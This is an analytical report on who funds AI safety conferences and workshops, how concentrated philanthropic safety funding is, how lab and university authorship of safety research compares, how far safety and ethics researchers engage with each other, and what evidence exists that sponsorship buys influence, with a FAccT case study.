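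IASEAI relies heavily on the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) lists a recommended grant of $1.85 million, and Future of Life Institute (2026) lists another of $1.95 million. Both are for general support, so they cover IASEAI's policy work and staff as well as its conferences.

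Impala, a database of nonprofit finances, also lists the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative as a donor to IASEAI in 2024. It records two grants, with a median of $875,000 and a maximum of $1.5 million, so the smaller grant must have been $250,000, and one donor gave 86 percent of the total. These amounts don't match the Future of Life Institute's own figures, perhaps because they cover a different period.

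AIES has the most varied backers. IE University (2025), which hosted the conference in Madrid, lists one lab (Google), four other companies (Lenovo, IBM, JPMorgan Chase and the software company AE Studio), two academic bodies (the *Artificial Intelligence Journal* and the computing society ACM's special interest group on AI) and a government agency (the US National Science Foundation). The National Science Foundation's sponsorship makes AIES look more like an academic security conference than like NeurIPS or ICML.

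Sponsoring AIES is also cheap. AIES's *Sponsorship Opportunities* (2025) lists Bronze at $5,000, Silver at $10,000, Gold at $20,000 and Platinum at $30,000, the price of Silver at ICML. Sponsors get publicity and free registrations, and the top two tiers also get a table. No tier includes a talk, though a company can ask to sponsor a reception, a student lunch or a best paper award.

If all eight organisations bought standard packages, AIES received between $40,000 and $240,000, compared with an estimated $3.3 million for ICML 2025. AIES uses the money to keep fees down and help students attend. At 2026 prices, one Platinum package costs as much as early registration for 120 student members.

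### A few donors provide most of the philanthropic money

The same few funders support much of the AI safety field. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running list on the Effective Altruism Forum, has figures for nine funders in both 2025 and 2026. These nine gave $541 million in 2025, including $400 million (74 percent) from Coefficient Giving, $35 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $10 million from Schmidt Sciences.

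The Herfindahl index for the nine funders is about 0.57, equivalent to fewer than two equal funders. The index for ICML's 2025 sponsors was about 0.02, equivalent to 48 equal sponsors. The gap is large, although the comparison is loose because the philanthropic total covers research and training as well as events, and some funders may pass on money from others. A change of priorities at Coefficient Giving could affect many safety organisations at once, including some that run events.

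For 2026 the *AI safety funder bulletin* forecasts that the nine funders will give $1.78 billion. Coefficient Giving's share would fall to 56 percent and the index to 0.38, partly because the OpenAI Foundation would start giving. The foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, gave nothing in 2025 but is expected to give $250 million in 2026, or 14 percent of the total.

Money from the OpenAI Foundation is hard to classify because it is legally philanthropic but comes from an organisation whose wealth is largely its stake in a lab. If the foundation starts to pay for safety events, the choice of category would determine whether a study finds a large increase in lab funding or none. The best solution is to report this money separately.

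### Workshops inside large conferences

A workshop at NeurIPS or ICML costs its organisers relatively little. The conference provides the room and equipment and collects the registration fees, so exhibitors that pay the conference also help fund its workshops, including any on AI safety. The organisers mainly need money for travel, prizes and meals. Many have no sponsors to list, although DL4C's workshop at NeurIPS 2025 had a sponsor list.

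Employers often pay for speakers' travel. Suppose a workshop invites five speakers whose trips cost $1,500 each. If three of them work for labs that pay for their travel, the workshop needs $3,000 instead of $7,500, and the labs have contributed $4,500 that doesn't appear on any sponsor list. A workshop without a travel budget also has a reason to prefer speakers who have rich employers or are already coming to the conference, and both are often true of lab researchers.

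Outsiders may have little information about who is involved in an event. For example, the FMAI Workshop (2026) named Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, and Manling Li of Northwestern University, but its programme committee was still incomplete. Li is also an Amazon Scholar, one of a group of academics who work part-time for Amazon.

FAR.AI held its San Diego and Seoul workshops alongside NeurIPS and ICML but separately from them, so it had to find its own venues and couldn't rely on the conferences' exhibitors to pay for them. It probably benefited from the conferences' timing, because many of the people it wanted to attend were already flying in at someone else's expense.

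Security conferences also host AI workshops. ACM (2025) lists Nicole Nichols of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks as a keynote speaker at AISec, a workshop on AI and security at ACM CCS. Nichols previously worked at Apple and Microsoft and has co-chaired an ICML workshop on machine learning for cybersecurity. Such people connect security with machine learning and industry with academia, but a study of main conference programmes could easily miss them.

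### Did the funders get to speak?

Of the ten safety events, only AIES has both a list of event sponsors and a partly usable list of speakers. The five invited speakers whose affiliations are recorded belong to six organisations, none of which was among the eight named sponsors. Six affiliations are missing, including those of both keynote speakers, so the true overlap could be higher. At Black Hat, by comparison, 37 percent of sponsors had a speaker.

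Sponsors did appear elsewhere in the AIES programme. Varshney of IBM was a conference chair and an author of one of the papers. Counting chairs, one of the eight sponsors had someone in a prominent role.

FAR.AI's funders can be used as a proxy for sponsors of the Alignment Workshops. How much industry sponsorship this shows depends on whether the Frontier Model Forum's four founders count as funders of FAR.AI through the Forum's support for the AI Safety Fund.

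| Workshop | FAR.AI's five named funders with a speaker | The Forum's four founders with a speaker | Speakers' organisations that are Forum founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego | None named | 3 of 4 | 3 of 25 (12%) |
| London | 0 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Seoul | 0 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 24 (4%) |

No funder is known to have had a speaker under the narrow definition, but three quarters of them had one in San Diego under the broad definition. The broad figure is not evidence that funding secured speaking slots, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be obvious guests at an alignment workshop whether or not they had contributed.

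The narrow figure for San Diego may be too low, because the programme included a panel of leading funders of alignment research and FAR.AI's summary doesn't name them. If Coefficient Giving or Schmidt Sciences was on the panel, at least one of FAR.AI's funders spoke at the event. Grant-seekers in the audience would probably have paid close attention to what the panel wanted to fund, so one such session could influence research more than a logo on a website.

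Event listings also omit some links between funders and speakers. For example, Max Tegmark, who spoke in San Diego, is listed under MIT and counts as a university speaker in the table, but he is also president of the Future of Life Institute.

Hosts and partners are easier to find on the programme than donors are. FAR.AI had two speakers of its own in San Diego, two in London and three in Seoul. IASEAI '25 took place at the headquarters of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, whose *Artificial intelligence update and media planner* (2025) lists its secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, among the speakers. A professor at IE University chaired the policy panel at AIES. At the Seoul Forum, the security company AIM Intelligence was a partner and helped run a workshop and contest on attacking AI systems. An organisation that wants a say in a safety event may do better to host or help run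 one than to give money.

### Do events with lab sponsors have more lab speakers?

In this sample, there is no sign that events sponsored by labs have more speakers from labs, but the comparison is very weak. Google sponsored AIES, but none of the five invited speakers with a recorded affiliation worked for a lab. The three Alignment Workshops had no lab among their named funders, yet 20 of their 96 speakers with a known employer (21 percent) came from labs.

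Five speakers are too few to show a difference. If labs supplied 21 percent of invited speakers at AIES, the chance that five speakers picked at random would include none from a lab would be 0.79⁵, or about 31 percent. The events also cover different subjects. AIES deals largely with the social and ethical effects of AI, on which philosophers and lawyers have a lot to say, while the Alignment Workshops deal with the technical behaviour of frontier models, which labs know best.

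The three Alignment Workshops are more alike, since they had the same host and, as far as is known, the same funders. Their lab share still ranged from 8 to 27 percent. Differences in sponsorship can't easily explain that range. Location and the choice of programme committee are more plausible explanations.

IASEAI would be a useful addition because it has philanthropic funding and covers a broad subject. Its best-known speakers in 2025 included the Nobel laureates Maria Ressa, Joseph Stiglitz and Geoffrey Hinton. DFKI's *IASEAI'2026 Conference* (2026) mentions Hinton and Bengio for 2026. Famous guests are weak evidence of who else is on a programme, as the San Diego event page shows, so a fair count would need the full list of speakers.

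Two events in Seoul may offer the most promising comparison. FAR.AI held its workshop there on July 6, 2026, and the Seoul Forum on AI Safety & Security, with Google and Microsoft among its partners, followed on July 7 and 8. Both could draw on researchers in the city for ICML, so location would not explain a difference in their speakers. If the forum had a much larger share of lab speakers than the workshop's 8 percent, that would be modest evidence that lab support and lab speakers go together, though the forum's government organisers might have invited the labs even without their support.

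## Who writes AI safety research, and do labs and universities write it together?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote less than 1 percent of the papers in the broadest collection of AI safety research. In a narrower collection, five large companies account for about a third. None of the main studies reports what share of safety papers companies and universities wrote together, though there is some indirect evidence. The studies do show that companies and universities concentrate on different risks, and that most safety papers ignore the neighbouring field of AI ethics.

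### Three definitions of safety

ETO, the Georgetown group that also counts cybersecurity papers, uses the broadest definition. It trained a model to find articles on anything commonly linked to AI safety or security. *Still a drop in the bucket* warns that the model sometimes picks up articles on other subjects, so the totals are estimates. An earlier ETO analysis, *The state of global AI safety research*, included data poisoning, gender bias and algorithmic fairness among its prominent topics.

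ETO counts 11,829 safety articles with an American author between 2019 and 2024, or 21 percent of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles overall. Google has 363. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the ten companies with the most articles, so each has at most 76, the number for Baidu in tenth place. The three labs together therefore have at most 515, or 0.9 percent of the total, though their true share could be higher because some articles lack affiliations. Carnegie Mellon University alone has 646. The definition of safety is broad enough that Bosch, which makes car parts and household appliances, ranks eighth among companies.

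Google has 119 of the roughly 5,500 articles in the most cited tenth, or 2.2 percent, which is more than three times its share of all safety articles.

Different editions of ETO's data aren't comparable. The 2018–2023 edition implies about 13,500 articles with American authors, more than the 2019–2024 edition, even though American output grew by 66 percent between 2019 and 2024. The most likely explanation is a change in ETO's data, since *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate records of authors' affiliations.

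In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked only at generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text and images. They collected papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "risk", "bias" and "testing", then used a language model to remove papers that weren't about safety or reliability. They credit 383 of the remaining 1,178 papers (33 percent) to companies, or 37 percent with fractional counting.

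These percentages are a poor measure of the field as a whole, because Strauss and colleagues chose the eleven institutions. Adding six more universities would have lowered the companies' share. In ETO's data, the same five companies have at most 965 articles, or 1.7 percent.

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, used the narrowest definition, including only technical research on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or be misused on a large scale. They found 80 such papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024.

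| Source | What counts as safety | Papers | Share from companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Anything commonly linked to AI safety or security | About 56,000 | At most 1.7% for the five companies that Strauss and colleagues chose |
| Strauss and colleagues | Safety and reliability of generative AI | 1,178 | 33% |
| Delaney and colleagues | Technical work against large-scale accidents and misuse | 80 | 100%, because they looked only at labs |

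A more useful figure would use a fairly narrow definition of safety research and include papers from every institution. The closest available source is probably the public dataset from *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), which has 1,780 safety papers but doesn't sort authors by sector. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh gathered some of the papers directly from 35 research labs and individual researchers, so a count of lab authors would probably be too high.

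### Preprints, blog posts and system cards

Safety researchers, especially those at labs, often publish outside conferences and journals. Strauss and colleagues took most of their papers from OpenAlex, a public research database that contained no Anthropic papers. After adding research from Anthropic's website, they counted 62 generative AI papers for the company under fractional counting. They didn't do the same for Meta, so their count for Meta is probably too low.

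They also left out system cards, the reports companies publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Many of these describe months of safety testing. Anthropic's sabotage risk assessment, which Sam Bowman presented in San Diego, would be easy to miss for similar reasons.

Including more of this material would raise the labs' share of safety research but could make labs look less collaborative. Suppose a conference has 100 safety papers, of which 20 have a lab author and 16 are mixed. If a researcher adds 20 blog posts and system cards written entirely by lab staff, the labs' share rises from 20 to 33 percent. The number of mixed papers stays at 16, but they fall from 16 to 13 percent of the total and from 80 to 40 percent of the labs' own output.

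Blog posts are also hard to compare between labs. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) counts 59 posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers by Google DeepMind, and uses a language model to judge from the title whether each one is about safety. The share of Anthropic's posts about safety fell steadily. Its safety teams may have published as much as ever while other teams posted more about products such as Claude Code, an explanation the article also considers.

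Preprints pose a different problem, since the same paper may appear online and again at a conference. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, excluded them partly for this reason. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included them because the latest safety research often comes out as preprints, and then removed duplicates. Their approach seems better for a study of labs, because excluding preprints avoids some double counting but misses work that labs never submit to a conference.

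### How many safety papers are mixed?

Strauss and colleagues report "surprisingly little co-authorship" between the companies and universities they studied, but they give no figure. The finding covers only those eleven institutions, so a paper by Anthropic and Oxford, or by Google and Toronto, wouldn't count.

They also gave each author a single affiliation, which hides some of the exchange between labs and universities. For example, Kasirzadeh lists both Carnegie Mellon and Google DeepMind on the paper with Gyevnár, who is also at Carnegie Mellon. That paper is mixed only if the Google DeepMind affiliation counts.

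The fractional counts suggest that companies work with outsiders fairly often. Fractional counting reduces the companies' 383 papers to 255, so authors at other institutions received about a third of the credit. Since each paper carries only one unit of credit, at least a third of the 383 had an outside author. If outsiders made up half the authors on the papers they co-wrote, they contributed to about two thirds of the 383. Some of them will have worked at nonprofits or other companies, so neither figure is the share of papers that companies wrote with universities.

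Delaney and colleagues' data can't fill the gap, because they included a paper only if a lab had published it on its website or the first author worked at a lab. At the general AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI, papers with both academic and industry authors usually had an academic as first author. If safety research is similar, the rule leaves out many papers that a student led with help from a lab.

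*What holds AI safety together?*, a post by social science doctoral students, maps who wrote with whom on 200 influential safety papers from 2015 to 2025, which the students picked by hand. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind were the three institutions with the most papers, but elite universities were better connected. The students conclude that the labs are "surprisingly insular".

Their own figures also show a lot of mixing between companies and universities. They scored institutions' preference for partners of their own type at 0.087, on a scale where 1 means that companies work only with companies and universities only with universities, and 0 means that type makes no difference. A lab can be insular, in that most of its papers are written only by its own staff, and still choose universities as often as companies when it does collaborate.

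However, the 200 papers have 1,815 different authors, an average of at least nine per paper, compared with 5.5 for AI preprints in 2025. Longer author lists alone make it more likely that a paper will have both lab and university authors. A commenter on the post pointed out that MATS, the training programme, has contributed to about 185 papers. The students replied that people in such programmes might list the university where they are studying. If a student in a nonprofit's programme wrote a paper with a mentor from a lab, it could therefore look like a collaboration between a lab and a university.

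Maganur and Kejriwal found that about a quarter of AI preprints in general have both academic and industry authors. The share for safety papers could be higher or lower. The best guess from these sources is that lab papers often have outside co-authors, but most safety papers have no lab author.

### Companies and universities study different risks

Delaney and colleagues sorted their 80 lab papers by topic. Nearly two thirds were about improving human feedback (31 papers) or mechanistic interpretability (19), the attempt to work out what is happening inside a model. Ten were about making models robust to unusual inputs and nine about testing for dangerous abilities. None were about the risks of AI systems interacting with each other, or about controlling a model that might be working against its developer.

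They attribute part of this pattern to companies favouring research that is useful to them. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful. They expected labs to have less reason to study interactions between AI systems. The list is now more than two years old, and some gaps have narrowed. In 2025, for example, OpenAI researchers published a paper on monitoring a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

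Strauss and colleagues also found that company safety research concentrates on alignment and testing before release, while work on ethics and bias is far more prominent at universities. Their agreement with Delaney and colleagues on alignment is weaker support than it appears, because they reused some of that group's data.

They also searched all the generative AI papers for words related to particular risks. The table shows some of their fractional counts as rates because the universities published more than twice as many papers.

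| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy, including false statements and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Flattery, persuasion and addiction | 16 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.9 |

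University papers were almost three times as likely as company papers to mention misinformation, and company papers were twice as likely to mention accuracy. Accuracy matters directly to paying customers, so commercial incentives are a plausible explanation, as Strauss and colleagues argue. But several of the company counts are below ten, so a few extra papers would change the rates considerably.

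Strauss and colleagues say companies severely neglect the risks of AI in everyday use. Only 4 percent of company papers covered the topics they searched for, but university papers were not much higher, at 6 percent. The main finding may be that few people in either sector wrote about these risks. Companies might also look better if the study had included system cards, some of which discuss persuasion and other effects on users.

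*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024) covers "responsible AI" research, which focuses more on ethics than AI safety research does. It found that most AI companies did little or none of this research, and that companies covered a narrower range of topics than universities.

### The divide between safety and ethics

AI ethics researchers mostly study harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination in hiring or mistakes by facial recognition. AI safety researchers focus more on models that behave in unintended ways, and many worry about future systems that people can't control. The two fields overlap on some problems, including how to explain a model's decisions and how to test models.

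Roytburg and Miller describe two arguments that keep AI ethics and AI safety apart. Some ethics researchers say that speculation about catastrophes diverts money and attention from people whom AI is harming now. Some safety researchers reply that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague for an engineer to act on. The first argument is about priorities and the second is about methods, so answering one wouldn't settle the other.

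Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured how much AI safety and AI ethics papers discuss each other's fields. They compared their 1,780 safety papers with 1,775 ethics papers from AIES and FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field, and separately on how far it combined the two fields' ideas.

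It scored 95.4 percent of the papers below 3 on both measures. Three quarters of ethics papers and 60 percent of safety papers never referred to the other field. Only 59 papers scored highly on both. Another 72 combined topics from the two fields without engaging with the other field's arguments, and 32 engaged mainly to criticise. Ethics papers made up 26 of those 32.

The language model's judgements are somewhat uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves, their scores at first agreed modestly with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the final agreement isn't an independent check.

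It's also unclear whether 95 percent is high, because the study has no other pair of neighbouring fields for comparison. Most papers in any such pair would probably count as disengaged. A paper on defending image classifiers against tampering, for example, has little reason to discuss workers' rights. Papers that never mention the other field are more worrying when both fields are working on the same problem, such as misleading benchmarks.

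### Do safety and ethics researchers write together?

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship instead. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for safety and ethics keywords, and used a language model to remove irrelevant matches. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both. They then linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

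They report that 83.1 percent of the links connected two people on the same side. The share was 73.5 percent for safety researchers and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers. Both are lower than the overall share because each link between the fields counts once in the total but against both fields when they are measured separately. For example, with 100 links within safety, 77 within ethics and 36 between them, the overall share is 177 out of 213 (83 percent), while the share is 100 out of 136 (74 percent) for safety and 77 out of 113 (68 percent) for ethics.

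If people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about half the links would have been between people in the same field. But part of the difference between that and the actual share comes from the method. Roytburg and Miller assigned each author a field based on the keywords in that author's papers, and co-authors share at least one paper. A safety paper with ten authors pushes all ten toward the safety label and creates 45 links among them. Someone who has written only safety papers can never be linked to someone who has written only ethics papers, because any paper they wrote together would count for both of them.

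Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels at random, but that doesn't solve this problem because shuffling also breaks the connection between a paper and its authors' labels. A fairer test would label each author using only papers written without the co-author in question.

About half of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had used both safety and ethics keywords. The fields seem separate, but probably less so than the 83 percent figure suggests. Another of the study's measures suggests a moderate gap. Chains of up to five co-author links connect 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels are assigned at random.

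### How much depends on a few people?

To find out who connects safety with ethics, Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between people in the two fields. The best-connected 1 percent of authors, about 46 people, were on 58 percent of these chains. The top 5 percent were on 88 percent. (The paper's abstract gives a similar figure for papers, but the results are for authors.)

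Roytburg and Miller take this as a sign that contact between the fields is fragile. But the top 1 percent would have been on 53 percent of the chains even if the safety and ethics labels had been random, because people with many co-authors are on many of the shortest chains in any network. Only about five of the 58 percentage points are specific to the divide between safety and ethics.

Their test of fragility is weaker still. After they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of chains that passed through the top 1 percent necessarily fell to zero, because that group contained only about 46 people and all of them had been removed. The share for the top 5 percent fell no faster than in the randomised networks.

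The students' map of 200 safety papers suggests that a small group also connects companies with universities. Fewer than 10 percent of the authors in the map had different affiliations on different papers, but they made up more than 60 percent of the authors who most often linked others. Most had moved between sectors in mid-career. Part of this result is automatic, because an author with only one paper in the collection can't list a new employer on a second one and is also less likely to link many people.

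People who change jobs probably carry knowledge between labs and universities, but neither study shows that the exchange would collapse without a few of them.

### How the two divides affect each other

The share of safety papers with a lab author can depend on whether ethics papers count as safety research. Suppose 30 percent of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's safety papers had a lab author, but only 5 percent of their ethics papers did. Counting both as safety research would lower the reported share from 30 percent to about 18 percent, solely because the definition changed.

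Labs and universities could also work together closely while ethics researchers remained outside. A lab might write half its alignment papers with professors and none with anyone who studies discrimination. Its share of mixed papers would be high, but it could still miss problems that ethics researchers know well. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a 2021 paper which noted that methods for reducing toxic language had made models more biased against marginalised groups, which a team that tested only for toxicity would have missed.

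The fields overlap most often on the question of whose values an AI system should follow. Among the 59 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh consider successful at bridging the fields, about 31 percent dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10 percent of the disengaged papers. None of the 59 dealt with robustness to attacks, compared with 20 percent of the disengaged papers. Labs are strongest in technical safety research, so ethics researchers may have the least contact with the work that labs do most.

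The divide may also affect governments. Roytburg and Miller argue that international reports on AI safety have concentrated on technical control and catastrophic risks while largely neglecting bias, and that UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics offer few technical solutions. A regulator who relied on only one of these sources would get incomplete guidance, even if company and university researchers had written it together.

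## Does sponsoring a conference buy influence over what is said there?

There is little evidence that sponsors change what researchers say at machine learning conferences, partly because few people have looked for it. The best study of companies at computer science conferences is about what the companies learn there, and it finds that they learn most where they both sponsor the conference and present papers. Sponsorship can therefore accompany exchange, whether or not it causes any. Studies of medicine and tobacco give more reason to worry about influence, but the companies in them had more to gain or lose from particular results than most conference sponsors do.

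### Five routes to influence

A sponsor could gain influence in several ways, and each would leave different evidence.

| Route | How it would work | Evidence it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of speakers | Organisers invite a sponsor's staff to keep the sponsor happy | The company gets more invitations after it starts paying than before |
| Choice of topics | Companies pay for events on subjects that suit them | Those subjects grow faster at events with company money than at similar events without it |
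| Self-censorship | Researchers soften or drop criticism of a sponsor | Changes between drafts and final papers, or admissions in anonymous surveys |
| Recruitment | Researchers avoid annoying a possible employer, or take a job and publish less | Job moves after conferences, and changes in what people publish around them |
| Access to researchers | Company staff meet academics and pick up their ideas early | Joint papers, and company patents that cite the academics' work |

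The Black Hat comparison covers only the choice of speakers and has no before-and-after figures. Self-censorship is the hardest to detect, because papers that researchers were afraid to write don't appear in any database. The evidence is best for access to researchers, which is also the least troubling of the five, since a company can learn a lot at a conference without changing what people say there.

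### What companies learn from the researchers they meet

In *Like Stars*, Baruffaldi and Poege (2025) asked whether companies use research more if they attend the same conference as its authors. Their data cover 6,846 computer science conferences from 1996 to 2010 and 4,800 companies that sponsored them or had authors there. They counted a company as using a paper if one of its patents cited the paper within five years.

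Companies go to conferences whose papers already interest them, so a simple count of their citations would be misleading. Baruffaldi and Poege therefore matched each conference a company took part in with up to two that it did not, from the same year and subfield and of similar size and quality. They then compared how often the company cited papers from each.

Authors who already know a company's researchers might choose the same conference, and the company might have cited those authors anyway. The study uses direct flights to get around this problem. In 2009, for example, Facebook took part in NeurIPS in Vancouver, which had direct flights from London but not from Xiamen, China. People are more likely to go to a conference that is easy to reach, and airlines don't choose routes based on which papers Facebook might want to cite. The flights work a little like a lottery that sends some authors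 to the company's conference and others elsewhere. Economists call this kind of chance variation an instrument.

A direct flight raised the probability that a paper was at the company's conference, instead of a matched one, by 6.9 percentage points. The published estimates imply that it also raised the probability of a patent citation by about 0.021 percentage points. If flights affect citations only by changing who attends, the papers that changed conference must account for that whole increase. The effect of being at the same conference is then

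0.021 ÷ 0.069 ≈ 0.30 percentage points.

This is small but large relative to the average citation probability of 0.17 percent. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.07 to 0.54. The simpler comparison, without flights, gives 0.12. The gap may be partly because the flight method measures the effect for authors who are sensitive to travel costs, and companies may have few other chances to meet them.

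The method would fail if cities with direct flights to the conference also had closer ties to the company. Baruffaldi and Poege reduce this risk by controlling for each pairing of a company with the region of a conference paper's authors.

The effect depends heavily on how the company took part.

| How the company took part | Increase in probability of a patent citation | Clearly different from zero? |
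|---|---|---|
| One paper, no sponsorship | 0.01 points | No |
| Two to four papers, no sponsorship | 0.87 points | Yes |
| Five or more papers, no sponsorship | 1.97 points | Yes |
| Sponsorship, no papers | 0.36 points | No |
| Sponsorship and at least one paper | 2.98 points | Yes |

The study detected no gain for companies that only sponsored a conference. Those that also presented papers gained the most, but the estimates are so uncertain that the difference between 2.98 and 1.97 could easily be due to chance. Some sponsors also presented many papers, which would raise their figure even without the sponsorship.

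Baruffaldi and Poege warn that these differences between companies aren't causal. The flights roughly randomise which authors a company meets, but the company chooses whether to sponsor. A company that cares a lot about computer vision will probably sponsor a vision conference, send more staff and file more vision patents. The pattern also holds among the 50 companies with the most scientists, so company size alone doesn't explain it.

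Companies that both sponsored and presented were also more likely to write papers with the authors they had met, and to hire them. On average, 53 percent of a company's conference papers had academic co-authors even before any such effect.

The benefits go mainly to people who are already well connected. The effect was larger for companies with many scientists and for authors with several recent papers at top conferences. It was about half a percentage point smaller for all-female teams than for all-male ones, with gender inferred from first names. A little-known group at a small university is therefore less likely than a famous one to find a corporate partner this way.

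Sponsorship is also only part of what a company spends on a conference. Google's sponsorship package at NeurIPS 2017 cost $40,000, while Baruffaldi and Poege put the cost of its participation at about $260,000, including staff time. They also interviewed people from more than 20 companies at two conferences, where recruiters said promotional stands worked better when the company's scientists were presenting too.

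The data end in 2010, before companies began to spend heavily on deep learning, and patents don't cover what companies keep secret. More importantly, the study tracks knowledge passing from researchers to companies, and a company could learn a great deal at a conference without influencing its programme, or influence the programme without learning much.

### Papers that companies fund

Companies also pay for research directly, through grants. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) studied 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, not including NeurIPS. It identified funders mainly from each paper's acknowledgements. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10 percent of the papers and public bodies or nonprofits funded 51 percent. The other 39 percent named no funder.

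Twelve percent of company-funded papers reached high citation rates, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of papers with no funding. Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers more often than papers with other types of funding did, but only by about 2 percent. They also cited newer work.

The citation gap doesn't show that company money improves research or buys attention for it, because companies may simply fund the strongest groups. Suppose papers from strong groups have a 20 percent chance of becoming highly cited and papers from other groups have a 2 percent chance, whoever pays. If strong groups write 55 percent of the company-funded papers, the share that becomes highly cited is

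0.55 × 20 + 0.45 × 2 ≈ 12 percent.

If strong groups write 11 percent of the papers with other funding and none of the unfunded ones, those shares are 4 and 2 percent. These match the study's figures, even though the money has no effect on any paper in this example.

Selection could also explain the insularity. If companies mostly fund groups that work on language models, those groups will cite each other, and will cite recent papers because the field changes quickly. A better test would compare groups that narrowly won a company grant with groups that narrowly missed one.

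The categories are also less precise than the title suggests. Gnewuch and Ruas classed a funder as industry if it was neither public nor nonprofit, which includes many companies besides the technology giants. Company employees may not acknowledge their employer as a funder, so some papers written entirely inside Google could be in the unfunded group. The study is also hard to use as evidence about conference sponsors, because a company can fund many papers without sponsoring a conference.

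### FAccT and its sponsors

FAccT, the conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, is a good case study because many of its papers are about the companies that pay for it. Google sponsored its first three conferences. In March 2021 the organisers suspended Google's sponsorship after the company fired two of its leading AI ethics researchers. One organiser, Michael Ekstrand, told Times Higher Education that the executive committee thought a pause was "in the best interests of the community" while it reviewed its policy (*Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts exit*).

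FAccT still took money that year from DeepMind, which has the same parent company as Google. In 2022 FAccT's steering committee voted to reject Google and Meta as sponsors, but DeepMind was again among the largest contributors, according to *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023). Barocas and Hildebrandt note that the committee might end up rejecting only companies with a recent scandal while accepting others that behave much the same.

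Their review gives the amount each sponsor paid in 2022, which conferences rarely publish.

| Sponsor | Type | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Company | $75,000 | 20.5% |
| Sony AI | Company | $75,000 | 20.5% |
| Amazon | Company | $75,000 | 20.5% |
| Luminate | Foundation | $75,000 | 20.5% |
| Sloan | Foundation | $20,000 | 5.5% |
| MacArthur | Foundation | $10,000 | 2.7% |
| Naver | Company | $10,000 | 2.7% |
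| LG | Company | $10,000 | 2.7% |
| Twitter | Company | $10,000 | 2.7% |
| Microsoft | Company | $5,000 | 1.4% |
| Total | | $365,000 | 100% |

The Herfindahl index, a measure of concentration, is 0.175 for FAccT's sponsorship payments. That is equivalent to about six sponsors paying equal amounts, compared with about 48 for ICML in 2025. FAccT probably also depended more on its sponsors than ICML does. Sponsors supplied 47 percent of FAccT's income, registration fees supplied 24 percent, and the rest came from a one-time fund of the computing society ACM.

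Microsoft paid the least of any sponsor but was still prominent at the conference. Microsoft (2022) lists 17 accepted papers, a keynote and two tutorials there that year. Its staff also held 7 of the 72 seats on the steering committee that votes on sponsors. Barocas, who works at Microsoft Research, is one of the seven, and the review acknowledges this conflict of interest. In all, 18 of the 72 members had ties to companies that often sponsor conferences.

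This is only one company, and its prominence could reflect the size of its research staff, as at Black Hat. But any influence companies have at FAccT is more likely to come through their employees than through the size of their sponsorship. Company staff still help to run the conference, and the 2026 organisers include people from Microsoft Research, Google and Uber, according to FAccT.

Some members of the community object to this arrangement. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) argue that companies take part to certify their commitment to ethics, and that the conference neglects the people whom algorithms harm. Their main example is a 2021 paper that audited hiring software from Pymetrics. The company paid the university team and agreed with it on the limits of the audit, and four of the paper's eight authors, including the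 company's chief executive, worked for Pymetrics. Young and colleagues see publication at FAccT as an endorsement of the result.

The Pymetrics case is a serious conflict of interest, but it concerns research funding, so a ban on corporate sponsors would not have kept the paper out. Young and colleagues ask for changes beyond sponsorship, including stronger rules on conflicts of interest, more room for activists, and a conference that encourages open disagreement instead of consensus.

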